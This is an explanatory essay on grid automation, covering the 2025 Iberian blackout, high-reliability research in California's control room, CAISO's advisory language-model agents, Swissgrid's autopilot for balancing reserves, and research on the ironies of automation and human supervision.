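Protection devices drove the cascade by automatically disconnecting generators, and many did so too readily. The panel found that some had lower thresholds than the rules required, and that others acted instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. When the transformer near Granada disconnected, the voltage on the transmission side was 417.9 kV, within the normal range, according to ESIG. Its protection device was responding to conditions on its own side of the connection.

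Correct settings would still have left little room for error. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, but generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The grid could therefore be within its permitted voltage range and still be close to mass disconnection.

Each device protected its own plant by passing the problem on to the rest of the grid. Plants need these operating limits because a burnt-out transformer can take months to replace, but thousands of limits that are each reasonable can together cause a blackout. The same could happen with AI controllers at many plants if each were set to protect its own equipment.

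Automatic load shedding also failed to prevent the blackout. When generation is lost, the frequency of the alternating current falls, and load-shedding equipment disconnects pumps and then customers until demand matches supply. The equipment activated as designed in both Spain and Portugal, but it is meant for a shortage of generation, and this collapse came from high voltage. EPRI warns that load shedding can make overvoltage worse, because disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which can raise the voltage further.

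Spain's grid therefore used slow manual control for tasks that needed speed, and some of its fast automation did harm. A fast response helped only when the rule behind it suited the fault. A more capable controller might have recognised that the usual response to falling frequency was wrong in this case, but the blackout doesn't show whether it would have.

### Simple remedies and a dispute over blame

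The panel's main remedies are ordinary engineering and do not depend on AI. According to Power Magazine, the panel recommends that grid companies automate their shunt reactors, keep voltage within the common European range and check protection settings. Wind and solar plants should respond to voltage wherever possible, and emergency schemes should be able to detect a rapid rise in voltage. Fixed rules can do most of this, and ENTSO-E described the solutions as "already technically feasible".

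Another remedy is to give operators better information. According to pv magazine, operators could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying. Several large conventional generators met their target less than 75% of the time. Operators who cannot see such a shortfall will struggle to supervise any controller, automatic or human.

Fault remains disputed, and the panel did not assign liability. The Insurance Journal (2025) reported that electricity companies blamed poor planning by Red Eléctrica and criticised the panel for including representatives of Spain's grid companies. Spain's energy minister, Sara Aagesen, said that voltage control at conventional power stations had worked as expected in Portugal but not in Spain. Red Eléctrica said that it "did not fail", according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple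 factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026). The Spanish regulator, CNMC (2026), said that the rules and tools needed to guarantee supply had existed at the time, and also recommended measures against abrupt voltage changes.

The panel found that more inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in speed, would not have kept the Spanish and Portuguese grids synchronised with the rest of Europe's, although a lack of inertia is a popular explanation for the blackout. The way Spain's rules required renewable plants to operate contributed to the collapse, but the amount of renewable energy, another popular explanation, was not the cause in itself.

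### What stopped, and when

Services failed in roughly the order their backup power ran out. Trains, trams, metros, lifts, traffic lights and electronic payments stopped immediately, according to *Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery*, a talk from the Spanish internet exchange ESpanix (Beck Peccoz, 2025). Shops that stayed open could take only cash. Home internet connections also failed, because few households have a battery for their router.

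People then turned to their mobile phones, just as the masts switched to battery power. Beck Peccoz estimates that mobile data lasted about two hours and calls about four hours.

Diesel generators kept many important sites running into the afternoon, but they needed more fuel. Most petrol stations could not pump without electricity, and failed traffic lights had caused jams that trapped the fuel tankers, so some generators ran out. Staff at a small data centre in Madrid drained fuel from their own cars, and had 20 minutes' worth left when the power returned. Police escorted a public water company's fuel tanker through the traffic to keep the company's central operations site powered.

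Hospitals, the water supply and the core of the internet largely kept working. Hohlfeld's *When the Lights Went Out* describes a study of four large internet exchanges, the sites where networks pass traffic to one another. Their traffic fell by 33% to 70% within minutes as people lost their connections, but it never stopped. Hours later, backup generators at a large data centre began to fail, which disrupted internet routing around the world more than the blackout itself had.

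Sites with power could not always provide a normal service. Beck Peccoz counted airports among the sites that kept running, but airlines cancelled 348 flights at Lisbon, according to Review Energy's *Portugal's critical sectors adopt renewable solutions in post-blackout recovery*.

*Blackout in Spain* (Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues, 2025) describes how the blackout affected emergency medical services, using accounts from emergency staff along with government and press reports. None of Spain's regional ambulance services had a plan for a blackout. Traffic held up ambulances, firefighters had to free people from lifts, and some emergency calls did not connect. Some services still had older VHF radios that did not depend on the mobile networks, but staff were often unfamiliar with them.

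Patients who used medical equipment at home had the least time. Home oxygen concentrators typically have no battery, and portable ones last between two and eight hours. Many patients went to hospital just to find a working socket, and at least one person died when a home ventilator failed. In Asturias, the one region for which Castro-Delgado and colleagues had call data, emergency calls fell slightly. They suggest that people may have been unable to get through, so the drop may not mean that fewer people needed help.

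### Four mobile companies in the same blackout

Portugal's four mobile companies lost mains power at the same moment, but some kept far more of their customers connected than others. Kehoe (2025), in *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, used signal data from phones to estimate the share of each company's customers who had no service at all. This share peaked at just over 16% for MEO, nearly 30% for NOS, almost 70% for Vodafone and more than 90% for DIGI.

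Kehoe attributes the gap mainly to backup power. MEO had large batteries at many of its sites, which delayed and reduced its loss of service. Vodafone's sites had batteries of different sizes, so its coverage fell in steps as each group ran out, reaching its lowest point about eight hours into the blackout. DIGI's loss of service passed 90% within four hours. All four operators switched off power-hungry 5G equipment to save electricity, so this does not explain the gap.

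NOS and Vodafone share equipment in rural areas, so the difference between them probably comes from the sites they run separately. The cause of DIGI's outage, which lasted more than a day, is less clear. Its network was new and concentrated in cities, where rooftops have little space for batteries. Kehoe suspects that central equipment in Lisbon also failed. If so, bigger batteries at the masts would not have been enough.

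The surviving networks also carried emergency calls from other companies' customers. Lusa's *Anacom calls for better public warning in future blackouts* (2025) reported that Anacom, Portugal's communications regulator, found the 112 emergency number severely restricted on fixed lines but still working wherever at least one mobile network was available. A DIGI customer within range of a working MEO mast, for example, could still call an ambulance. This fallback fails if all the companies' batteries run out at the same time.

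In June 2026, Spain's digital ministry announced a decree, due by the end of the year, that would require companies to maintain mobile coverage for four hours in a blackout (*Óscar López anuncia que el Gobierno obligará a mantener la cobertura móvil*, 2026). On 28 April 2025, four hours would have lasted until about 4:30 p.m. At 10:55 that night, Spain had recovered only 55% of its power supply. The rule would give people time to get home and call relatives, but it would not require coverage for the whole of a blackout that long.

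### How many people died

Officials confirmed seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal. Four of the eight resulted from fires or carbon monoxide, after people used candles, generators or other substitutes for mains power. Researchers have since looked for less visible deaths with the same general method used to study the New York blackout of 2003.

*Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) used Spain's daily mortality monitoring system to estimate 147 additional deaths over the day of the blackout and the two days after it. The 95% confidence interval runs from −35 to 330, which includes zero. Deaths were slightly below the expected number on the day itself, then 84 and 83 above it on the next two days. The confidence intervals for those two days run from about 22 to 145.

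Excesses of this size also occur in ordinary weeks. The three-day figure was the twelfth highest of the 162 days that García-García and colleagues compared, all from the same part of spring in six years. The blackout interrupted the monitoring system for a few days because civil registries could not send in their records, but this did not affect the final counts.

In *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026) separately estimated the additional deaths with Bayesian models, which combine earlier data and assumptions to give a range of plausible values. The models accounted for temperature, holidays, the COVID-19 pandemic and regional differences. For the same three days, they estimated 167 additional deaths in Spain, with a 95% credible interval of 28 to 300, and 6 in Portugal, with an interval of −65 to 73. The result for Portugal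 gives no clear sign of an effect.

The second result is stronger because its interval excludes zero, but the two studies do not independently confirm each other, since both count deaths in the same country on the same days. García-García and colleagues found the largest excess among people aged 65 to 84, while Konstantinoudis and Riou found it among those aged 85 and over, especially women. Over the full week, the Bayesian study's estimate of excess deaths in Spain falls to 72, with an interval from −202 to 319. This may be because some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have, or because a short effect is hard to see in a longer period.

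The blackout probably killed more people in Spain than the official count, perhaps more than a hundred, though the true figure could be much lower. The 2003 blackout killed an estimated 90 people in New York City, which has about a sixth of Spain's population, so Spain's toll per person was much smaller. Mild weather may be part of the reason. The same failure during a heatwave, when people depend on air conditioning, could have been far deadlier.

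### Restarting the grid

Most power stations need electricity to start, for pumps, fans and control equipment. After a total blackout, a grid company can bring in power from a neighbouring country or use black-start units, which are generators that can start without the grid. Each unit first supplies a small area, called an island, and operators gradually add customers and join the islands together. Supply and demand have to match at every step, or the island collapses.

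Spain restarted its grid using black-start units and power from France and Morocco. Portugal started from two of its own power stations and later connected to Spain. By 3:30 p.m. eight islands were running in Spain, according to Power Peak Digest, but several attempts had failed. Power Magazine names Galicia, Cantabria and Andalusia among the areas that had to wait for power from neighbouring zones.

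The panel found several reasons for the delays. Some black-start units were difficult to start. Solar and wind plants that operators could not control made the islands unstable, because they could feed in power when an island had too few customers to use it. The blackout also disabled some of the communications that people needed to end it. Voice communications failed at local distribution companies and power stations, although the transmission companies' own systems kept working, so someone coordinating a restart could have a working telephone but nobody to answer the call. Beck Peccoz described the same problem at ESpanix, which had a satellite phone for emergencies but found that everyone it wanted to call was offline.

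Portugal restored its transmission grid at 12:22 a.m. Spanish time on 29 April, and Spain did so at about 4 a.m. Some customers waited longer because restoring the transmission grid does not automatically reconnect every local network. About 99% of Spanish demand was restored by 7 a.m.

For future blackouts, the panel recommended that voice and data links between grid companies and important power stations have at least 24 hours of backup power and run on networks separate from the public ones. It also called for joint exercises for the companies involved and realistic tests of black-start units every three years. Automating the reactors would not remove the need for these measures. If a faster controller made blackouts rarer, operators would get less practice at real restarts, so the exercises would matter more.

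## What high-reliability research found in California's grid control room

The Iberian blackout is evidence for automating tasks that people are too slow to do. Some of the best-known evidence for relying on people comes from the control room that runs most of California's grid. Researchers began studying the control room in 2001, during the state's electricity crisis, and concluded that the grid's reliability depended on the operators' ability to improvise.

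### Organisations that rarely fail

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied how some organisations run hazardous systems with very few failures, rather than working backwards from accidents. Their subjects were the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant. Such places became known as high-reliability organisations. They cannot learn mainly by trial and error, because the first error may destroy the ship or the reactor.

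Roberts lists the main findings in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. On routine days decisions followed the hierarchy, but in an emergency they passed to whoever knew most about the problem, regardless of rank. Managers left operational decisions to the people nearest the work and intervened only when they saw something about to go wrong. Staff trained continuously and checked each other's safety-critical decisions. The carriers had twenty kinds of communication device, from radios to phones powered by the speaker's voice. Karl Weick and colleagues later added that staff were suspicious of success and treated a long period without near misses as a sign that they were not looking hard enough.

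Roberts acknowledges that in most of this research, the researchers chose organisations they already considered reliable. Without a comparison group, the research cannot show which habits matter, because a plant that later has an accident may have had the same habits. The original project also studied units within larger organisations, and a well-run control room is weak evidence that the rest of the company is well run. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which owns Diablo Canyon, also owned the gas pipeline that exploded in San Bruno in 2010 and killed eight people.

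### Inside the electricity crisis

In the late 1990s California separated the running of its grid from the ownership of power stations. A new body, the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), had to balance supply and demand using power stations that belonged to other companies. In 2000 and 2001 supplies ran short, traders manipulated the market and prices soared. PG&E filed for bankruptcy, and CAISO had to order rotating blackouts on several days. *High Reliability and the Management of Critical Infrastructures* (Schulman, Roe and colleagues, 2004) uses the case to examine how organisations with competing interests can provide reliable service when nobody is in continuous command of them all.

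The researchers interviewed operators and watched them at work. *High Reliability Management*, by Schulman and Roe, follows the control room until 2006, by which time new market software had changed the operators' job. The operators used conventional software throughout, so the study compares people with older automation and contains no direct evidence about modern AI.

A nuclear plant keeps its output steady by keeping its surroundings steady. Guards control who enters, the reactor runs at a constant level whatever the demand, and written procedures cover most of the work. CAISO's operators could not keep their surroundings steady, because a distant fire could disconnect a line and demand changed throughout the day. *A control room metric for evaluating success and failure* (2017), an article from the same research, argues that operators can keep the supply steady in such conditions only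 by varying their own methods. A rule that made every shift respond the same way could therefore make the service less reliable.

### Four ways of working

Schulman and Roe distinguish four "performance modes" by how volatile conditions are and how many options operators have. The table applies them to an imaginary hot day.

| Mode | Volatility | Options | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just-in-case | Low | Many | On a calm morning, operators decide which of several idle power stations to start if a large one fails |
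| Just-in-time | High | Many | A fire disconnects a line, and operators improvise a combination of new routes and extra generation |
| Just-for-now | High | Few | With reserves almost gone, operators ask a power station to postpone an urgent repair until the evening |
| Just-this-way | Reduced by the order itself | Few | Operators order local companies to disconnect customers in rotation |

Just-for-now is the riskiest mode. Postponing a power station's repair gets the grid through the afternoon, but makes the station more likely to break down when operators have nothing left to replace it. In just-this-way mode, operators give up part of the service to keep the rest manageable. The whole network has to follow a single emergency plan, which leaves less to chance.

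For grid operators, a crisis begins as they run out of options, not when the lights go out, as the public usually thinks. By the time customers lose power, the operators may already be regaining some options. A company that counts only service interruptions would miss an afternoon of quick fixes that happened to work. Recording the hours spent in just-for-now mode would give it an earlier warning, whether a person or an AI system was in control.

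### Why outside designs can remove options

Schulman and Roe attribute reliability to people who work between general design principles and individual cases. These operators recognise patterns across the whole grid and keep a mental stock of scenarios that they can adapt to local conditions. Suppose a design study rates a line at 1,000 megawatts. An operator may know that fires often start near it on windy afternoons, and that losing it would overload a second line 200 kilometres away. The operator can then reduce the flow before anything fails. Neither the design study alone nor experience of a single substation would prompt that decision.

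Emergencies can change how closely operators examine the grid. In a simulated recovery that the researchers observed, a shift manager recalled never having "stared so hard at such a small piece" of line. After the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, the head of PG&E's distribution unit credited its fast recovery mainly to supervisors who "just stayed the hell out of the way".

Rules written after a crisis can take away this flexibility. An operator can reverse an instruction to a power station within minutes, but a new regulation may last for years. Software can have the same effect. *Transitioning to Autonomy* (Schulman, 2015) describes two conventional optimisation software projects at CAISO.

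The first system arrived in October 2004 and searched every five minutes for the cheapest way to balance supply and demand. According to CAISO's own assessment, it was meant to reduce how often dispatchers intervened and used their own judgement. Its early errors were easy to spot, such as an instruction for 5 million megawatts, about a hundred times the state's peak demand. Later errors were harder to detect, and operators could no longer follow the logic of some instructions.

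Operators regained some control by deliberately entering inaccurate demand forecasts. If the software was going to schedule 300 megawatts too little, for example, one could raise the forecast by 300 megawatts. Engineers then used these workarounds to tune the software. The method worked, but it would mislead any other program that relied on the same forecast.

The second project automated a day-ahead market with 3,000 pricing points, and CAISO introduced it all at once. Its designers tried to turn operators' past responses into if-then rules. One operator complained that the software "squeezes every megawatt out of the system", so that any help in an emergency had to come from the reserves. The software was working as intended, and it caused the loss of slack that Dobson and colleagues described.

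Schulman's evidence is mainly observations and operators' comments, with no count of disturbances before and after the changes. New software often has a bad first year, and people may resent a program that replaces their judgement. Roe responds to the charge of resistance in *A National Academy of Reliable Infrastructure Management*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reporting that none of the many operators interviewed opposed an innovation that gave them more options or made their tasks less volatile. Roe therefore proposes judging new technology by whether it gives operators more or less room for manoeuvre in practice.

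That is a good test for software that advises or schedules, but it is too strict for very fast tasks. Automatic switching of Spain's shunt reactors would have taken a decision away from operators who had no time to make it. Schulman accepts that automation can improve reliability when there are few things to control, action and feedback must be fast, and conditions vary little. The risks grow when there are many things to control and predicting the system takes experience. Reactor switching must be fast and involves few things to control, but the voltage swings before the Iberian blackout show that conditions are not always stable.

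### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow had reached a gloomier conclusion in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that small failures in a complex system can combine in ways that no designer foresaw and no operator understands at the time. If the system is also tightly coupled, the damage is done before anyone can work out what is happening. Adding safety devices may not help, because they add more parts that can interact. Perrow also saw an organisational dilemma in such systems, because people on the spot need to use their judgement to handle the complexity, but tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses.

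The aircraft carriers seem to have avoided this dilemma by following the hierarchy on routine days and deferring to expertise in emergencies. Their record is weaker evidence against Perrow's argument about unforeseen combinations of failures. By "normal" he meant that accidents are built into a system, however rare, so ten years without one are compatible with both theories. He also considered power grids tightly coupled but fairly predictable in how their parts interact, which makes a well-run grid an easier case than a nuclear plant.

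Scott Sagan compared the theories using the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many near misses, even though the absence of any accidental nuclear detonation in the United States looked like a triumph of high reliability. One night in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned that alarm into the signal to launch nuclear-armed fighters. The pilots were heading for take-off when an officer stopped them.

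Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow, because the safety equipment had created a danger nobody had planned for. He also found that organisations tended to play down such incidents, which limited what they learned. Yet in Wisconsin a person noticed the mistake and stopped the aircraft. The near misses show that the system was more dangerous than its record suggested, but not whether good organisation or luck prevented something worse.

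Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and colleagues criticised both theories in 2009. They argued that high-reliability research confuses reliability with safety. A reliable component does what its specification requires, but reliable components can interact dangerously. In Spain, some protection devices disconnected solar plants exactly as their settings required and helped spread the blackout. Leveson and colleagues also doubted that front-line staff can always tell whether a sensible local decision is safe for the whole system. They disagreed with Perrow too, arguing that engineers can prevent many of these accidents by identifying the states a system must never enter and designing controls that keep it out of them.

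La Porte and Rochlin had already replied to Perrow's side that they were describing how certain organisations perform so well, not claiming that those organisations could avoid accidents for ever. Schulman and Roe partly answer Leveson, because they define high reliability as the safe and continuous provision of a critical service, and the operators they studied had a view of the whole grid. But the definition does not help when safety and continuity conflict, as when PG&E cuts off customers in windy weather to keep its lines from starting wildfires.

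Schulman (2021), in *Reliability, uncertainty and the management of error*, disputes the claim that some failures are unpredictable and therefore unavoidable. Schulman argues that in accidents from Three Mile Island to the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, someone knew or should have known the crucial facts, but the people in charge either did not receive them or disregarded them. Reliable organisations also treat unfamiliar conditions as a reason to stop. For example, operators shut down a reactor when they are uncertain of its state.

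The first argument is vulnerable to hindsight bias. After an accident, investigators can usually find a warning, but they rarely count the similar warnings that no accident followed. The second argument applies poorly to a grid, because stopping is the failure operators are trying to prevent.

The two camps' practical advice overlaps more than their theories do. Perrow's argument supports paying for buffers and fallbacks, because a company will eventually need them. Schulman and Roe's supports paying for skilled operators with room to act. Buffers such as an idle power station provide much of that room, so a company that sells off its spare capacity also limits what its operators can do.

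### How far the findings apply to AI

In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with an automated defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. The navy responded by adopting high-reliability practices on cruisers of that type. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) concludes from such cases that the people and the AI system should be judged together, and that organisations should not use AI where they cannot achieve high reliability.

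Dietterich, a computer scientist, cites South Wales Police's use of face recognition, which produced 234 correct matches and 2,451 false alarms at 15 events. Staff with time to check each alarm could cope with that error rate, but an officer facing an armed suspect could not. An AI controller that is acceptable at a large waterworks with a full night shift may likewise be unsuitable for a company where one person watches six sites.

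*Machine Failing* (2024) draws a different lesson from the Vincennes and three other military cases, arguing that procurement officials and contractors made software choices that "set end-users up to fail". This supports Roe's complaint about designs imposed from outside. Training can help operators cope with a badly designed AI controller, but the most important decisions may come years before it reaches the control room.

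In *Robust human organizations* (AIhub, 2019), a second version of Dietterich's essay, the AI system can also halt operations, as any member of a high-reliability team can. That suits a flight deck, where a pause is usually safe. On a grid, it would be better to let the AI block a proposed change and leave the equipment as it is.

Schulman warns against applying the findings beyond organisations that run mature, well-understood technology and can readily agree on what counts as an error. Electricity grids largely meet both conditions, but learned controllers may not. Engineers cannot work out their behaviour from physical principles, and a supplier may replace the model before operators have much experience with it. Some errors, such as pushing the voltage above a limit, would be obvious, but others would be open to argument. If an AI system approves maintenance on a line and the grid runs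 short of power three weeks later, the cause could be the approval, the weather or both.

Engineers can partly imitate the operators' habit of stopping in unstudied conditions. A separate check could compare incoming readings with the controller's training data and hand control to a person when they fall outside it. The check might still miss an unusual combination of ordinary readings, and the person would need skills that automation tends to erode.

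Perrow's theory may apply to AI more directly. The software designer Alan Chan argues, in Reason's *Artificial Intelligence*, that AI tends to make the systems it is used in more complex and more tightly coupled. Whether a person has time to think depends largely on what the AI is connected to. There is time when it summarises documents, but there may not be when it sends commands to hundreds of power stations.

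Schulman and Roe's findings are useful as a description of what the operators' job requires, including a view of the whole system, several available options and the freedom to change methods. The research doesn't show that only people can do the job. Schulman and Roe studied people because people were doing it, and the software they criticised dates from the 2000s. There would be a good case for giving more autonomy to an AI system that met these requirements in realistic tests of difficult conditions.

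### Generative AI in the same control room

In July 2025 CAISO was piloting Genie, a set of language-model agents from the software company OATI, to help manage outages. An outage here means that a power station or line is out of service, often for planned maintenance. Customers usually keep their power, but if CAISO lets the wrong two lines go out of service on the same day, losing a third may cause the grid to fail.

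Staff had done much of the checking by hand. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, they read each request, looked up past outages and operating procedures, and ran calculations to estimate the effect on the grid. Genie divides this work among agents. One picks out important terms and flags discrepancies, another finds similar past outages, and another writes nightly reports. During the pilot, staff tested the agents separately because language models can invent facts.

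The tool also retrieves relevant documents before it answers a question, so staff can check the answer against its source. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan describe CAISO's rule in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*: the tool's suggestions are advisory, and operators make the final decision. Genie therefore has much less direct influence on the grid than the 2004 software, which decided every five minutes how much power to call for.

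By 2026 the tool was in daily use. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that each night it analyses more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes. One agent now monitors critical outages continuously and warns staff of new problems. The system also shows the spare capacity in each part of the region, which staff could not see in one place before. Reviewers still make the final decision. By Roe's test this is a good use of AI, since it gives reviewers more information without removing any of their options.

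Khuhro works for OATI. The published results measure speed but not how often Genie misses a dangerous combination of outages. When the audience at a 2026 engineering conference asked about missed events, the panel, which included CAISO, recommended comparing the tool with established methods and keeping people as a second line of defence.

That defence depends on how much time the reviewers have. CAISO receives about 700 new requests a day across the western region it oversees, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of staff time, or three and a half minutes each. The second check could improve if CAISO uses the time Genie saves to review difficult cases, but if it cuts staff hours instead, reviewers will keep the final decision and have less chance of catching what the tool missed.

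## Switzerland's AI for balancing the grid

Swissgrid, the company that runs Switzerland's transmission grid, lets an AI system act, whereas California's grid agents only advise. The system, Optimizer Autopilot, forecasts the gap between electricity supply and demand, chooses a reserve to close it and activates the reserve without an operator approving each activation.

### Three layers of reserve

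Generation has to match consumption to keep the grid's frequency steady. Electricity suppliers plan their deliveries in quarter-hour blocks, but clouds, broken turbines and poor forecasts upset the plans. Swissgrid owns no power stations, so it pays others, mostly large hydroelectric plants, to raise or lower their output at short notice. The industry calls this "control energy".

Swissgrid's *Balancing Roadmap Switzerland 2026–2030* describes three reserves that take over from one another after a failure.

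| Reserve | What activates it | Time to full output |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | Equipment at each plant reacts to the frequency by itself | 30 seconds |
| Secondary | Swissgrid sends plants an automatic signal every second | 5 minutes |
| Tertiary | Swissgrid orders it at least 2.5 minutes before the plant starts to adjust | 10 minutes from the start of the adjustment |

The AI mainly controls the tertiary reserve. If it expects a shortage of 200 MW in the next quarter-hour, it can order tertiary energy in advance, so that the grid needs less energy from the secondary reserve. This saves money and keeps the secondary reserve available for sudden failures. According to ElCom's *Potenza di regolazione ed energia di regolazione 2025* (2026), the Swiss electricity regulator's summary of reserve costs, extra energy from the secondary reserve cost 31.3 centimes per kilowatt-hour in 2025, against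 14.5 from the tertiary.

The faster reserves correct the AI's mistakes. If the AI orders 200 MW and the shortage turns out to be 250 MW, the secondary reserve supplies the other 50 MW. A large error is more serious because it uses up that reserve. If the AI wrongly orders plants to cut 300 MW, the secondary reserve has to make up the difference. If a power station then fails and removes another 400 MW, the secondary reserve has to supply 700 MW.

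Spain's operators had about a minute to switch on their shunt reactors before the Iberian blackout. But tertiary reserve works in quarter-hours, so a person has time to approve an order. Swissgrid removed the approval step because of the operators' workload and the cost of their decisions.

### From student theses to autopilot

*Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, an article by Steiner on Swissgrid's blog, traces the project to several Master's theses that identified the potential savings. A team from the company's technology, market and operations departments then built a prototype on a new internal data platform. Operators were sceptical because they had been activating control energy for decades and saw no reason why a machine should do it better.

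The tool went into use in May 2024 as decision support. It recommended activations, and a person carried them out. Operators hardly used it, partly because it took too much time. Swissgrid brought interns into the control centre to help increase its use. The teams then agreed to try full automation and put it into operation between January and May 2025. According to the roadmap, autopilot mode started in April.

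Following the recommendations had become a job in itself for the interns, so the approval step took labour without necessarily adding much judgement. The project manager described a high usage rate as the common goal, but that rate measures how often people follow the tool, not whether its recommendations are right.

The roadmap lists short-term forecasts of the grid's imbalance and of market prices as inputs. Swissgrid's *ML & Optimization Engineer* (2026), a job advertisement, describes the method as a combination of machine learning and optimisation, and says that no other European transmission company had run such a system before. The company is now expanding the system into a family of connected modules. Swissgrid wants applicants who enjoy "vibe coding" (having an AI write software from loose instructions) but understand that the final details must be "rock solid".

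### How much it has saved

Swissgrid (2026) estimates that the tool saved about €20 million in control energy costs in 2025. The regulator's figures are consistent with the tool's purpose. Secondary energy fell from 339 gigawatt-hours in 2024 to 259 in 2025, while the cheaper tertiary energy rose from 772 to 902. The total cost fell by 63 million Swiss francs, to 177 million.

Other changes contributed to that fall. Swissgrid (2026) credits both the AI and better solar forecasts for a 22% drop in secondary activations over the first ten months of 2025. ElCom found that a new price cap of €1,000 per megawatt-hour had reduced the most expensive offers of secondary energy. Swissgrid does not explain in its public descriptions how it separated the AI's €20 million from these effects. Doing so requires estimating what operators would have ordered in each quarter-hour without the tool, and their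 choices would have changed as the forecasts improved.

### The unpublished threshold

Swissgrid says the system activates reserves automatically "up to a certain threshold". It has not said what the threshold measures, what its value is, or whether equipment outside the AI enforces it. An operator presumably decides above the threshold, which might explain why Swissgrid's *Annual Report 2025* describes the tool as making recommendations, while its blog describes the tool as fully automatic.

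How often people decide depends heavily on the threshold's value. ElCom's *Besondere Ereignisse in der Regelzone Schweiz im Jahr 2025* (2026), a review of the year's most extreme imbalances and prices, counts 531 quarter-hours in which the imbalance exceeded 500 MW. If the threshold applied to the size of the imbalance and stood at 500 MW, people would have decided in 1.5% of the year's quarter-hours. At 100 MW, judging by the spread of ElCom's data, they would have decided in roughly half. People would get very little practice at the higher threshold because they would handle only the hardest cases, while the lower one would keep them busy with ordinary cases.

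Steiner says operators still "regularly check and categorise" the results. *Optimizer Autopilot*, Swissgrid's product page, says the system frees them for "higher-level control and monitoring". Neither account specifies how often they check, how they override the system or how often they have done so. The obvious fallback is to order tertiary reserve by hand, as operators did until 2025, while the secondary reserve covers the gap. Swissgrid has not described this fallback publicly or said how often its staff practise it.

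Britain is planning a similar change through its Volta programme. *The Volta programme*, by Britain's electricity system operator NESO, describes the centrepiece, a system called the Grand Optimiser that NESO is developing with Tapestry, a project at Alphabet's innovation lab X. It is meant to improve the instructions that the control room sends to power stations, wind farms and batteries. The published work is still design, and consists of an architecture for several optimisation programs that must work together, a development plan and a mock-up of the operators' screen. There are therefore no operating results to compare with Switzerland's. A separate project with the Smith Institute covers verification and validation. NESO has not said how much the finished system will do without approval.

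### Three expensive days

In its review, ElCom raises questions about how the Optimizer acted on three days in 2025. On one of them, 3 February, Swissgrid activated secondary and tertiary reserves in opposite directions, with activations of more than 200 MW, so one reserve partly cancelled the other. The price of balancing energy passed €3,000 per megawatt-hour. ElCom asks whether the Optimizer acted unfavourably and recommends developing it further to reduce such conflicts.

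A sudden change in the weather caused a similar conflict on 2 March. Solar output had been below forecast, then rose above it at about 1 p.m. Tertiary plants kept adding power although Switzerland now had a surplus, and the secondary reserve had to remove about 300 MW. ElCom says only that the Optimizer may have played a part.

Both days came before autopilot mode started in April, so they are not evidence that the tool performs worse on autopilot than with human approval. If the tool recommended those activations, a person approved them.

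On 6 September the autopilot was running. France had called on Switzerland to absorb 400 MW of surplus power under an emergency agreement, which used up many of the cheap tertiary offers. Switzerland's own tertiary activation then roughly doubled, and the price reached €6,826, the highest of the year. ElCom warns that if the Optimizer ignores such foreign calls, it leaves out some of the costs of choosing tertiary over secondary reserve. The system could then choose the option it calculates to be cheapest and still increase the total cost.

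There was no blackout on any of these days, and the costs were small compared with the reported saving. At €3,000 per megawatt-hour, 300 MW for a quarter of an hour costs €225,000, so €20 million would pay for almost 90 such episodes. The days are more useful for showing how to supervise the autopilot. An operator can't recalculate every choice it makes, but can see when two reserves are acting in opposite directions. A simple alarm could report this after a few minutes.

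### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Once operators no longer approve the AI's actions, they only have to watch it and take over if necessary. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why this is difficult in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about process plants and aircraft that researchers still cite.

She argues that designers automate tasks because they consider people unreliable, but leave people whatever they cannot work out how to automate. The operator therefore gets a collection of leftover tasks, including handling the situations the designers found hardest.

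The first of these leftover tasks is watching the system. Laboratory studies had found that even motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Checking the computer's decisions is no easier, because a company installs the computer to weigh more factors, faster, than a person can. A person therefore cannot verify its reasoning as it works and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Swissgrid itself argues for the autopilot on the grounds that the task is too complex for people to analyze in real time.

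Operators who take over from automation need skills that it no longer lets them use. They also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators working manually would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone who has to step in after an alarm doesn't have that time, and the task takes more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong.

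The problem can stay hidden for years, because the first people to supervise an automated plant learned by running it manually. A Swissgrid operator hired in 2015 ordered tertiary reserve for a decade before the autopilot arrived, while one hired in 2030 may have done it only in training. This leads to Bainbridge's last irony, that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the largest investment in training people.

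### What experiments have found

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey tested part of this argument in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Each experiment compared people working with different degrees of automation, from help with gathering information to systems that chose and carried out actions. They examined how routine performance, workload, awareness of the situation and performance after an automation failure changed as the degree of automation rose.

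With more automation, routine performance clearly improved and workload tended to fall, but awareness and performance after a failure got worse. This harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. Onnasch and colleagues combined the results by statistical significance, so their study is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

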